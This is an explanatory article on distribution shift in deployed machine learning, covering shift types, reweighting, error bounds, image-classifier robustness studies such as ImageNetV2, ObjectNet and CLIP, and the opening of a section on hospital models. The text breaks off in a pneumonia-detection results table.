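# Distribution shift in deployed machine learning, and how small changes in the environment lead to unexpected behaviour

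## What distribution shift is, and how a small change can have a large effect

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. A model learns from examples rather than from rules that someone writes down. To train one to recognise spam messages or tumours, engineers collect thousands of cases with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. The outputs are usually also right for new cases that resemble the old ones, but in use the model also receives cases that don't. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list some ordinary causes: a camera mounting wears and starts to vibrate, more rain falls than anyone planned for, one piece of software works in Celsius while the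 rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit, or a car designed for American roads is driven in Britain.

Distribution shift often causes a loss of accuracy that an operator can measure and tolerate. Sometimes, a change that looks trivial produces behaviour that no test had shown, for one of two different reasons. The input may be out-of-distribution, meaning that inputs of its kind were rare or absent in the training data, even if the change looks minor to a person. Or the input may be ordinary, and the system itself turns a small difference into a large one.

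### What a test score covers

Before release, developers split their examples into training data, which they use to fit the model, and test data, which they hold back to measure how well the model does on cases it was not trained on. Deployment data are the inputs the model receives after release, usually without the correct answers.

A model receives an input x, which has a correct answer y. The joint distribution P(x, y) is how often each combination of the two occurs in a given setting. For one person's mailbox, x is a message, y is whether it counts as spam, and P(x, y) is the share of all mail that has that content and that label. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines the absence of shift as P_train(x, y) = P_deploy(x, y), meaning that the joint distribution is the same in training and in use. Any difference between the two is a distribution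 shift.

To measure how well a model f performs, developers choose a loss function L, which scores each output against the correct answer. The simplest gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss is the average score over everything the setting can produce, with each case counted as often as it occurs:

R(f) = Σ P(x, y) × L(f(x), y), summed over all pairs (x, y)

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the error rate. The formula contains both the model and the distribution, so a model's accuracy can change when the distribution changes, even if the model stays the same.

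Nobody knows P(x, y) in full, so developers estimate the expected loss by averaging the loss over the test data. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) reviews the theory that justifies this estimate. When the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the sample average is probably close to the true value, and a larger sample tends to bring it closer. If a model gets 93% right on 10,000 fresh examples, the usual margin of two standard errors is about half a percentage point either way.

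That margin accounts for chance in which examples were drawn for the test set, and it does not apply to data from a different distribution. When developers split one dataset into training and test sets, both sets have the same peculiarities. If the dataset contains a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer there but not in other settings, a model that relies on it will get a high test score. More testing on the same dataset will not fix this. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, call it "fundamentally impossible without assumptions" to bound a model's error under shift, and the rest of the theory is largely about which assumptions to accept.

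### Covariate, label and concept shift

Probability theory gives two ways to split the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of answer y given input x, and P(x | y) is the probability of input x among the cases whose answer is y. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same. *Machine Learning Q and AI* (Raschka, 2024) illustrates them with a spam filter.

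In covariate shift, how often each input occurs, P(x), changes, while the right answer for each input, P(y | x), stays the same. The filter's new users get longer messages, from senders in another time zone, but what makes a message spam has not changed. Redko and colleagues give the example of an employee who takes the spam filter from an office mailbox and installs it at home. The filter has processed almost only professional mail, so it may classify many messages from friends and family as spam.

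In label shift, the frequency of each answer, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs that go with each answer, P(x | y), stays the same. Raschka's filter was trained on a collection that was half spam, then used on a mailbox where spam makes up a tenth of the mail. The spam itself looks the same as it did in training.

Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input, so P(y | x) changes. For example, a shop's newsletter is wanted mail until the reader unsubscribes, but after that the same newsletter is spam.

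Papers use these terms inconsistently. Tamang and colleagues use "concept shift" for the arrival of kinds of things that were absent from training, such as a fox shown to a program that sorts dogs from cats, while Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the appearance of a new class. Raschka's definition of label shift holds P(y | x) fixed, which looks like a mistake because his own example needs P(x | y) to be fixed. Real shifts also tend to combine several types, and the right description depends partly on what causes what. A disease causes its symptoms, so it is reasonable to suppose that it looks much the same where it is common and where it is rare, as label shift assumes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that causation runs the other way in weather forecasting, because today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain, and calls the idea of label shift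 incoherent there.

Label shift can have a large effect on how well a medical test works. Suppose a test flags 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy people (its specificity). Doctors develop it in a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, and a health service then uses it to screen a population where 2% have it.

| Per 1,000 people | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
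|---|---|---|
| Ill people whom the test flags | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy people whom the test flags | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Flagged people who are ill | 180 of 260, about 69% | 18 of 116, about 16% |
| People whom the test classes correctly | 900 | 900 |

The share of flagged people who are really ill, which doctors call the positive predictive value, falls from about 69% to about 16%. In the clinic a positive result meant probable illness; in the screening programme it is a false alarm five times out of six. Yet the test has not changed, and neither has its overall accuracy, which is 90% in both places. Someone who watched only the accuracy figure would see nothing. (Since the same positive result now means something different, P(y | x) has moved here too, as a by-product. What makes it label shift is that ill people and healthy people each produce the same results as before.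 If the screening programme also found milder cases that the test tends to miss, sensitivity would drop as well, and that would be more than label shift.)

Covariate shift can show up directly in the accuracy figure. Take a classifier that decides whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, and suppose that it is right 95% of the time by day and 60% of the time by night. If 95% of the test photographs date from daytime, its score is

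0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 93%.

Put the same classifier on a vehicle that drives as much by night as by day, and the score becomes

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% ≈ 78%.

The classifier was already weak on night photographs when it was tested, but the test data contained so few of them that they lowered its score by only two points.

### Reweighting the old data

If the shift is purely a covariate shift, there is a correction that needs no new answers, only new inputs. Developers give each old example a weight equal to the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training:

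w(x) = P_deploy(x) / P_train(x)

This is importance weighting, which current papers trace to work by Shimodaira in 2000. If ℓ(x) is the model's average loss on input x, the expected loss in use is Σ P_deploy(x) × ℓ(x). This equals Σ P_train(x) × w(x) × ℓ(x), a weighted average over the training distribution, because P(y | x), and therefore ℓ(x), is the same in both settings. As *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains, the weighted loss is then an unbiased estimate of the loss under the new distribution. Developers can use it to evaluate an existing model or, more commonly, to train a new one with more weight on the cases under-represented in the training data.

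In the pedestrian example, each day photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each night photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10. With those weights, the old test set gives 78%, the correct figure for the new mix.

Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. In a test set of 1,000 photographs, 50 would be taken at night, and those 50 now supply half of the estimate. The margin of two standard errors grows from under two percentage points to about seven. This example has only two groups of inputs, but real inputs have many more dimensions, and *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that the variance of weighted estimates may rise sharply as the number of input features grows. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2017) describes how a handful of examples can dominate the calculation when the weights are very uneven. Developers also usually don't know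 the weights and have to estimate the ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work assumes that the ratio either has an upper limit or is known exactly. Importance weighting nevertheless remains a common approach, according to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), which also cautions that it can be unstable when data are finite.

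A more serious problem than imprecision arises when the training data contain no night photographs. The weight for a night photograph then has a zero in the denominator, and there are no examples to reweight. The method needs overlap, meaning that every kind of input that occurs in use must have had some chance of occurring in training. It also fails under concept shift, because the weights correct how often inputs occur but don't update the old answers. For example, if a reader has unsubscribed from a newsletter, a filter cannot learn this from last month's copies marked "wanted", however heavily they are weighted.

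Developers cannot tell from the inputs alone whether they are in the safe case. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, stress that nobody can verify the covariate-shift assumption statistically. For more general shifts, weighting methods typically need a small set of examples with correct answers from the new setting, according to *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026). That is sensible, but it loses the original idea's advantage of not needing such answers.

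### A ceiling on the error

A different approach is to ask how bad things could get. The classic answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the training distribution the source, S, and the distribution in use the target, T, and they consider a classifier h with two possible answers, which belongs to some class H of classifiers (all the settings of a given neural network, for instance). For every h in the class,

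ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the error rate in the target, which developers want to know. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the error rate in the source, which they can measure.

The quantity d(S, T) measures the distance between the two collections of inputs, using the classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. d(S, T) is twice the largest gap between those fractions across all pairs, so it ranges from 0 to 2. It can be estimated without knowing the correct answers for the inputs. In practice, one trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better it succeeds, the further apart the two collections are.

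The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both settings, and training on the source alone is unlikely to produce good results on the target. Concept shift contributes to λ because when the same input has different right answers in the source and the target, any classifier must get it wrong in at least one of them.

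To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, this rate is at most ½ d higher in the target than in the source. In the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. When developers estimate d from m inputs from each of the source and target, the bound has an additional term for sampling error, 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m), where v (the VC dimension) measures how rich the class is and δ is the probability, chosen in advance, that the whole statement fails.

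Such a bound limits the target error but does not predict it, because it does not depend on where a particular classifier makes its mistakes. In the pedestrian example, the source error is about 7%. Between the two mixes, 45% of the photographs have moved from day to night, so ½ d is 45% for any class of classifiers rich enough to tell a dark picture from a bright one. If we make the generous assumption that some classifier in the class is nearly perfect in all light, λ is close to zero and the upper bound on the target error is about 52%. The actual error is about 22%. Another classifier with the same 93% test score but no weakness in the dark would have the same bound and an actual error of 7%.

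If the training data had been all day photographs and the deployment data all night ones, ½ d would be 100%, and the bound would guarantee only that the error rate is at most 100%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the bound becomes vacuous whenever the class can separate source from target perfectly, which is easy for a modern network. The other weakness is that nobody can estimate λ without correct answers from the target, as Breitholtz and Johansson observe, so users of the bound must assume that λ is small. They computed four other bounds from the same literature on two image tasks, handwritten digits and X-rays, under conditions that favoured the theory. All four were vacuous, and some became tight only with a refinement that uses part of the training data to find a better starting point.

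Rosenfeld and Garg's own method bounds the error of a particular classifier on target data. They train a simple second classifier, a critic, to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. If the two still disagree only a little on target data, the first classifier's error there is probably low. The bound held in nearly all of their experiments on image collections, including cases where accuracy fell by as much as 70%. It assumes that the classifier disagrees with the true answers no more than it disagrees with the critic.

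### How far the world moved, and how strongly the system responds

In the pedestrian example, accuracy fell from 93% to 78% because 45% of the photographs moved from day to night, and each one that moved lost 35 points of expected accuracy. Multiplying 0.45 by 35 gives about 16 points, which matches the drop apart from rounding. The share of photographs that moved describes the environment, while the accuracy lost on each describes the system, and the two can vary independently. A spam filter that doesn't use the sender's time zone loses no accuracy when every sender moves to another continent, but a different system may fail because of a change too small for anyone to notice.

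Amplification is any process that turns a small difference in conditions into a large difference in behaviour. It can happen when a system crosses a threshold, when feedback compounds, or when the system is chaotic. People who are surprised by a failure have often looked only at the environment, seen that almost nothing changed, and assumed that the effect would be proportionally small.

Most classifiers use a threshold in their last step to convert a graded score into a decision. A car, for example, might brake when it estimates the probability of an obstacle at above 50%. If a speck of dust on the lens lowers the estimate from 50.1% to 49.9%, the car drives on. If the estimate had been 97%, the same speck would have made no difference. Dust may therefore have a tiny average effect, which a test that reports averages may miss, even though it reverses the decision in a few cases. The number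 of decisions that change depends on how many cases lie close to the threshold, and that depends on the distribution. Hodge and colleagues illustrate covariate shift in this way, with the boundary between two classes staying where it was and the data shifting close to it.

Unlike a threshold, which acts once, feedback acts repeatedly, because the output of one round becomes part of the input to the next. A familiar example is a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker. If each trip around the loop multiplies a sound by 0.9, only half a percent of it remains after fifty trips, and nobody hears anything odd. If the factor is 1.1, the sound grows 117-fold over the same fifty trips and becomes a loud howl. Moving the microphone one step closer to the loudspeaker may be enough to change the factor from 0.9 to 1.1. Some machine-learning systems form similar loops, for example when developers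 retrain a model on data that its earlier outputs helped to produce, or when a robot's small mistake carries it into an unfamiliar position where it makes a larger one.

Chaos also needs repetition, but a chaotic system never settles, whereas the loudspeaker's howl grows predictably until the equipment can go no louder. Chaos is the exponential growth of tiny differences, from step to step, in a system that is deterministic (the present state fixes the next one exactly) and bounded (the state stays within a limited range). Edward Lorenz found it in a simple model of the weather. Boundedness is essential to the definition. The balances of two savings accounts at the same interest rate also drift apart exponentially, but they are easy to predict because both just keep growing.

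The Lyapunov exponent measures the speed of the separation. It is the average rate at which two nearby states of a system move apart. For a rule f that turns each state x into the next, it is the long-run average of the logarithm of the slope of f along the path:

Λ = the limit, as n grows, of (1/n) × Σ ln |f′(x_i)|, summed over the first n states

While two paths are still close together, the gap between them changes on average by a factor of e^Λ per step. Differences die out if Λ is negative, and in a chaotic system Λ is positive. (Most books write Λ as λ, which Ben-David and colleagues use for something unrelated.)

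The standard small example is the logistic map, a rule that biologists use as a toy model of an animal population from one year to the next:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

Here x is the population as a fraction of its greatest possible size, and r sets the growth rate. At r = 4 the map is chaotic. Starting from x = 0.2, the next values are 0.64, 0.9216, 0.2890 and 0.8219, and they never settle into a cycle. The substitution x = sin²θ shows why, because the next value, 4 sin²θ cos²θ, equals sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle, and therefore the gap between any two nearby angles, while x, as a squared sine, stays between 0 and 1. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln 2, about 0.69.

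A second population that starts at 0.2000000001 differs from the first by 10⁻¹⁰. The gap roughly doubles at each step, so it is of the order of 10⁻⁷ after ten steps, 10⁻⁴ after twenty, and about a tenth after thirty. Since 2³³ is roughly 10¹⁰, the gap is of order one after about 33 steps, which is as large as the range allows, and from then on the two populations are effectively unrelated. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only ten steps.

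All of this can happen without a distribution shift. Both starting points are ordinary, and over a long run both populations spend the same share of time in each part of the range. The individual path becomes unpredictable but the distribution does not change, so a method that looks for unfamiliar inputs would detect nothing.

A classifier that processes one photograph and stops can be extremely sensitive, but it is not chaotic. Near a threshold, or where its internal function is steep, an invisible change to the picture may reverse its answer. However, the Lyapunov exponent, which is used to test for chaos, is an average over an unlimited number of steps, and the classifier takes a fixed number, even if it has a hundred layers. If engineers connect its output to something that alters its next input, such as a car's steering wheel, the steps repeat, and it makes sense to ask whether the classifier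 and the car together are chaotic.

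## Image classifiers tested on newly collected photographs

Building a new test set by the same procedure as an old one is one of the mildest ways to create a distribution shift. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, such as goldfish and thrones, and CIFAR-10 contains much smaller pictures in ten categories. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers against the same two test sets, so some of the apparent progress might have been adaptation to those particular pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets with the original procedure and running existing models on them.

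### Rebuilding ImageNet

Recht and colleagues collected new photographs from the original sources. For ImageNet, they used the photo-sharing site Flickr and considered only pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals, because cars and mobile phones have changed since. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then looked at grids of 48 candidate pictures and selected the ones that showed a given category. The instructions closely followed the original ones, and at least ten workers saw each picture. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the labelling, which students had done for the first version. The new ImageNet test set, now known as ImageNetV2, contained 10,000 photographs, and the new CIFAR-10 test set contained 2,000.

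Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) had reported drops of 4% to 10% in a first version of the CIFAR-10 experiment. The table gives five of the ImageNet results.

| Model | Old test | New test | Drop | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
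| PNASNet, the best on the old test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 and 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 and 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 and 44 |
| AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 and 64 |
| Fisher vectors, an older method without a neural network | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 and 65 |

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, since the margin of error on 10,000 photographs is at most about one point. Overfitting to the old test set is a more plausible explanation, but the newer models' lead over older ones grew on the new pictures. Each additional point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 to about 1.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Overfitting should have shrunk the lead, because the newest models came out of the longest series of adjustments against the old pictures and their scores should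 therefore have been the most inflated. Recht and colleagues concede that they could have missed one kind of overfitting: if reuse of the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the newer models would have kept their lead.

### How readily annotators agreed

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and traced much of the difference to a detail of how the photographs were selected. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it as an example of its category. For the category "throne", nearly all workers would pick a throne in plain view, while perhaps six in ten would pick an ornate chair in a dim corner.

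"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested models on three new versions of the ImageNet test set, all drawn from the same pool of Flickr pictures, with wrong labels removed by hand. The versions differed in selection frequency, the share of crd workers who judged that a picture showed its labelled class. In the version matched to the original ImageNet, selection frequency averaged 73%, and the models lost an average of 11.8 percentage points of accuracy. They lost only 3.2 points in the version that averaged 85%, and gained 2.1 in the one that averaged 93%. The choice among three sets of correctly labelled photographs therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and those with similar accuracy.

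The matching was also flawed. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains the flaw with coins. Suppose you have a pile of coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins, and you flip every coin ten times. About one in a thousand of the fair coins will land heads all ten times, matching the rigged ones, but in its next ten flips such a coin will probably land heads about five times. Similarly, the pool of Flickr candidates contained many ambiguous photographs, and with only about ten workers per photograph, some of these got a high selection frequency by luck. A procedure that picks photographs by their measured frequency will include the lucky ones, so the new test set will be harder than it appears.

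Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the frequencies with 40 workers per image. The original photographs averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had found a slightly higher average for the new ones. After a statistical correction for the remaining noise, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

This helps explain the drop, but the classifiers look just as sensitive. A difference of under five points in how often people agreed on the label accounts for about eight points of accuracy. This is close to a pure covariate shift, because only the mix of photographs changed. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which human accuracy was similar on both test sets.

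### ObjectNet and ImageNet-C

Other researchers deliberately varied how objects were photographed. Photographs from the web tend to show a chair upright, in a room, from about eye level, and a classifier can rely on the room to identify the chair. For ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues introduced in 2019, volunteers and paid contributors photographed household objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet, so researchers can test ImageNet classifiers on it without retraining them.

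Accuracy falls much more on ObjectNet than on ImageNetV2. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), a small classifier trained on ImageNet photographs and their captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet, 24.0% on ImageNetV2 and 9.1% on ObjectNet. It lost about a quarter of its accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNetV2 test and about 70% on ObjectNet's rearranged objects, though ObjectNet's categories are not quite the same as ImageNet's.

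Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that Barbu and colleagues had given the classifiers whole scenes containing several objects, so a model might name the wrong one. Isolating the object recovered around 10–15% of the reported performance loss, but Borji agreed that the remaining drop was drastic. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) provides some direct evidence that backgrounds matter too. Removing or swapping the backgrounds of the training pictures considerably improved accuracy on ObjectNet.

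In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by applying 75 computer-generated corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, snow and heavy compression, to the existing ImageNet test photographs. Since the photographs are otherwise identical, any loss of accuracy must come from the corruption. The ResNet models were much more accurate than the older AlexNet, but they found a negligible change in relative robustness, meaning how much accuracy a model loses on corrupted photographs compared with its accuracy on clean ones.

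This test may be harsher than real use. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes later researchers who point out that a model gets no chance to adjust to a corruption on ImageNet-C, even when the same one appears many times. A car that drives into fog records thousands of foggy images in a row, and its software could use the first few to adapt to the rest.

### Accuracy on the line

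The regular pattern in the ImageNetV2 results proved common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on shifted data. On a suitably stretched scale, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. For models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, it explained 98.4%. Old methods and modern networks fell on the same line. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on 1% of the data also stayed on the line, though it was less accurate on both the familiar and the shifted data.

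In these experiments the drop in accuracy was large, but it could be predicted from a classifier's score on the original test set. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives no reason to expect this, since it limits the error in the new setting without predicting it.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce such a line, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Suppose that each photograph has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and that the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, averaging over the photographs gives

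accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ, called the probit, to both sides turns the right side into (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is a linear function of skill. A classifier has the same skill on both test sets, so its two probits are linear functions of each other.

If the new photographs are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's probit should fall by the same amount. The table above allows a rough check. ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, or by 0.34 on the probit scale. Subtracting 0.34 from the other classifiers' old probits predicts accuracies of about 73% for PNASNet, 43% for AlexNet and 23% for Fisher vectors. The measured values were 72.2%, 44.0% and 24.1%, so the same drop of 0.34 predicts the new accuracies to within about one percentage point for classifiers of very different quality.

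If a model's old score already predicts its new one, a high score on shifted data may only mean that the model is good in general. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model lies above the line. They call this its effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

The function β gives a model's predicted accuracy on the new test set, based on its accuracy on the old one. Recht and colleagues' straight-line fit for ImageNetV2 is β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2, in percentage points, so a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should score about 63% on ImageNetV2. If it scores 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

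Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Developers had tried to make 86 of the models more robust, for instance by training them on distorted pictures. Most of these methods gave no benefit on newly collected photographs, even where they helped against artificial noise. Effective robustness can also mislead on its own. On a test with neighbouring video frames, models trained against adversarial examples (pictures with tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier) scored 6.7 points higher than predicted from their accuracy on ordinary pictures. But the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without this training. They had lost even more accuracy on ordinary pictures, which lowered the prediction.

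The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections, though the gain was small at the time. Some models trained on a billion Instagram pictures lay 1.5 points above the line. Quantity alone was not enough, since another model trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection lay slightly below it.

### CLIP and the breadth of its training data

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was much more accurate on shifted pictures than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. It learned from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web, by matching each picture to its own text. To classify a picture, the user lists the names of the categories, and CLIP picks the name that fits best. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples from ImageNet. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*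 (2021), the CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted pictures by up to 75%. Fang and colleagues report a drop of 6 percentage points on ImageNetV2, where most ImageNet models lost 12.

One reason may be that a model not trained on ImageNet cannot learn its peculiarities. When OpenAI's researchers used ImageNet's training pictures to fit a simple classifier on top of CLIP, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%. Accuracy also rose on ImageNetV2, but it fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and by 4.7 on a set of artistic renditions. Average accuracy over seven shifted test sets fell slightly, so the improvement was mostly specific to ImageNet, and almost all of the effective robustness disappeared.

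But CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and Fang and colleagues tried to separate them. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained some models on the photographs with this text and others on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. The models trained with text stayed roughly on the ordinary line, so language by itself added no robustness. The researchers also trained a model on a collection of 15 million varied web pictures, which they labelled by searching the captions for category names. This model came close to the results of CLIP's method on the same collection without using a language model. They concluded that the variety of the pictures was the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Language helped indirectly, because captions allow developers to use pictures that nobody has sorted into categories.

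I see no reason to doubt the direction of this result, but the models in the caption experiment were weak, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Applying the result to the strongest versions of CLIP means assuming that it also holds for much more accurate models. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question.

Another possible explanation for CLIP's robustness is that its training set of 400 million pictures from the web includes some of the test pictures. OpenAI's researchers looked for duplicates in 35 test collections and found a median overlap of 2.2%. Overlap raised the overall score on a collection by at most 0.6 points, and ObjectNet had no overlap because its pictures were newer than the training set. However, training pictures that resemble test pictures can help even if they aren't copies. *Benchmarking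 Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that overlap might explain at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts, and reports that CLIP is not robust to artificial ones. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that removing training pictures according to their similarity to a test set affected CLIP more than it affected ResNet-18, a conventional classifier.

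These explanations overlap, because if a training collection is varied enough to contain sketches, odd angles and cluttered rooms, test pictures of those kinds are no longer out-of-distribution. OpenAI's researchers tested this with handwritten digits, which were almost absent from CLIP's training data. CLIP got 88% of them right, less than a simple statistical method that works directly on the pixels. The researchers wrote that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization" and instead relies on a collection so large that everything will be inside it. Broad training data helps in the situations it covers but gives little protection in others.

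### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found shifts for which accuracy on the original test data predicts little about accuracy on the new data. In one dataset, models detect tumours in microscope images of tissue, and the new test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data and stains its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one, so their original test scores would not have helped a developer choose among them.

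The pattern was also weaker on CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise added, where the line explained only 44% of the variation. Miller and colleagues traced part of this to the noise varying independently from pixel to pixel, whereas neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to vary together. When they added noise with the same correlations as the pictures, the line explained 93%. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line, and models without that pretraining followed another, less closely.

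### Results from 2026

Most of the classifiers in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores do not indicate how accurate current models are. Researchers still disagree about how well a test score predicts accuracy in a new place. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026), an opinion article in *PLOS Biology*, argues that biologists use benchmark scores to claim that a model will work elsewhere, which would require errors in use to be proportional to errors in the test. No test set can cover every combination of distance, angle, background and other species that a wildlife camera might record. One of the article's examples is a 2020 study of a network trained on over 3 million camera pictures from 18 studies across the United States. The network classified about 97% of pictures correctly when they resembled its training data,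 but as few as about 36% in other collections from the same region.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also suggest that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside highly constrained settings. That is too strong if it includes comparisons between models, because Miller and colleagues found that the model that did better on the old data usually did better on the new data too. But it is a fair warning about the scores themselves, and the tumour images show that even the ranking of models can change on new data. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray mention another such case from recent work on bird flocks, where the models with the best benchmark scores did not give the most accurate results when researchers checked them by hand. They want authors to publish their test images, state the conditions in which a score should hold, and link to online tools with which users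 can try a model on their own labelled pictures.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on matching categories from two others. On the harder of the two, ResNet-18 fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, and ViT-B/16, a newer design, fell from 98.8% to 91.5%. Three models are too few to establish a linear relationship between the old and new scores, but their ranking stayed the same. The gap between these two models grew from 0.6 points to about 7, so models with similar scores near 100% can still perform quite differently on new photographs.

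Users may not notice such a drop, because the classifier still returns a label. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, Murray warns that a wildlife model can work badly and still seem very confident. Almansour and Tonguz tested software meant to raise an alarm when the pictures change. One method reliably detected the change from a batch of only 16 pictures. Judging pictures one at a time was much harder. With ResNet-18 on the harder collection, a setting that caught 95% of the unfamiliar pictures also raised false alarms on at least 83% of the familiar ones.

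## Hospital models: a pneumonia detector and a sepsis alarm

When a medical model moves from one hospital to another, the scanners, the mix of patients and the way doctors record diagnoses all change. The usual check is external validation, testing a model on data from a site or period that was not used to build it. When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues published *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), they knew of no earlier study that had externally validated neural networks that read X-rays.

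### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The model was an ordinary image classifier first trained on ImageNet photographs.

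Medical researchers usually report a model's AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the score at which a hospital chooses to raise an alarm.

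| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
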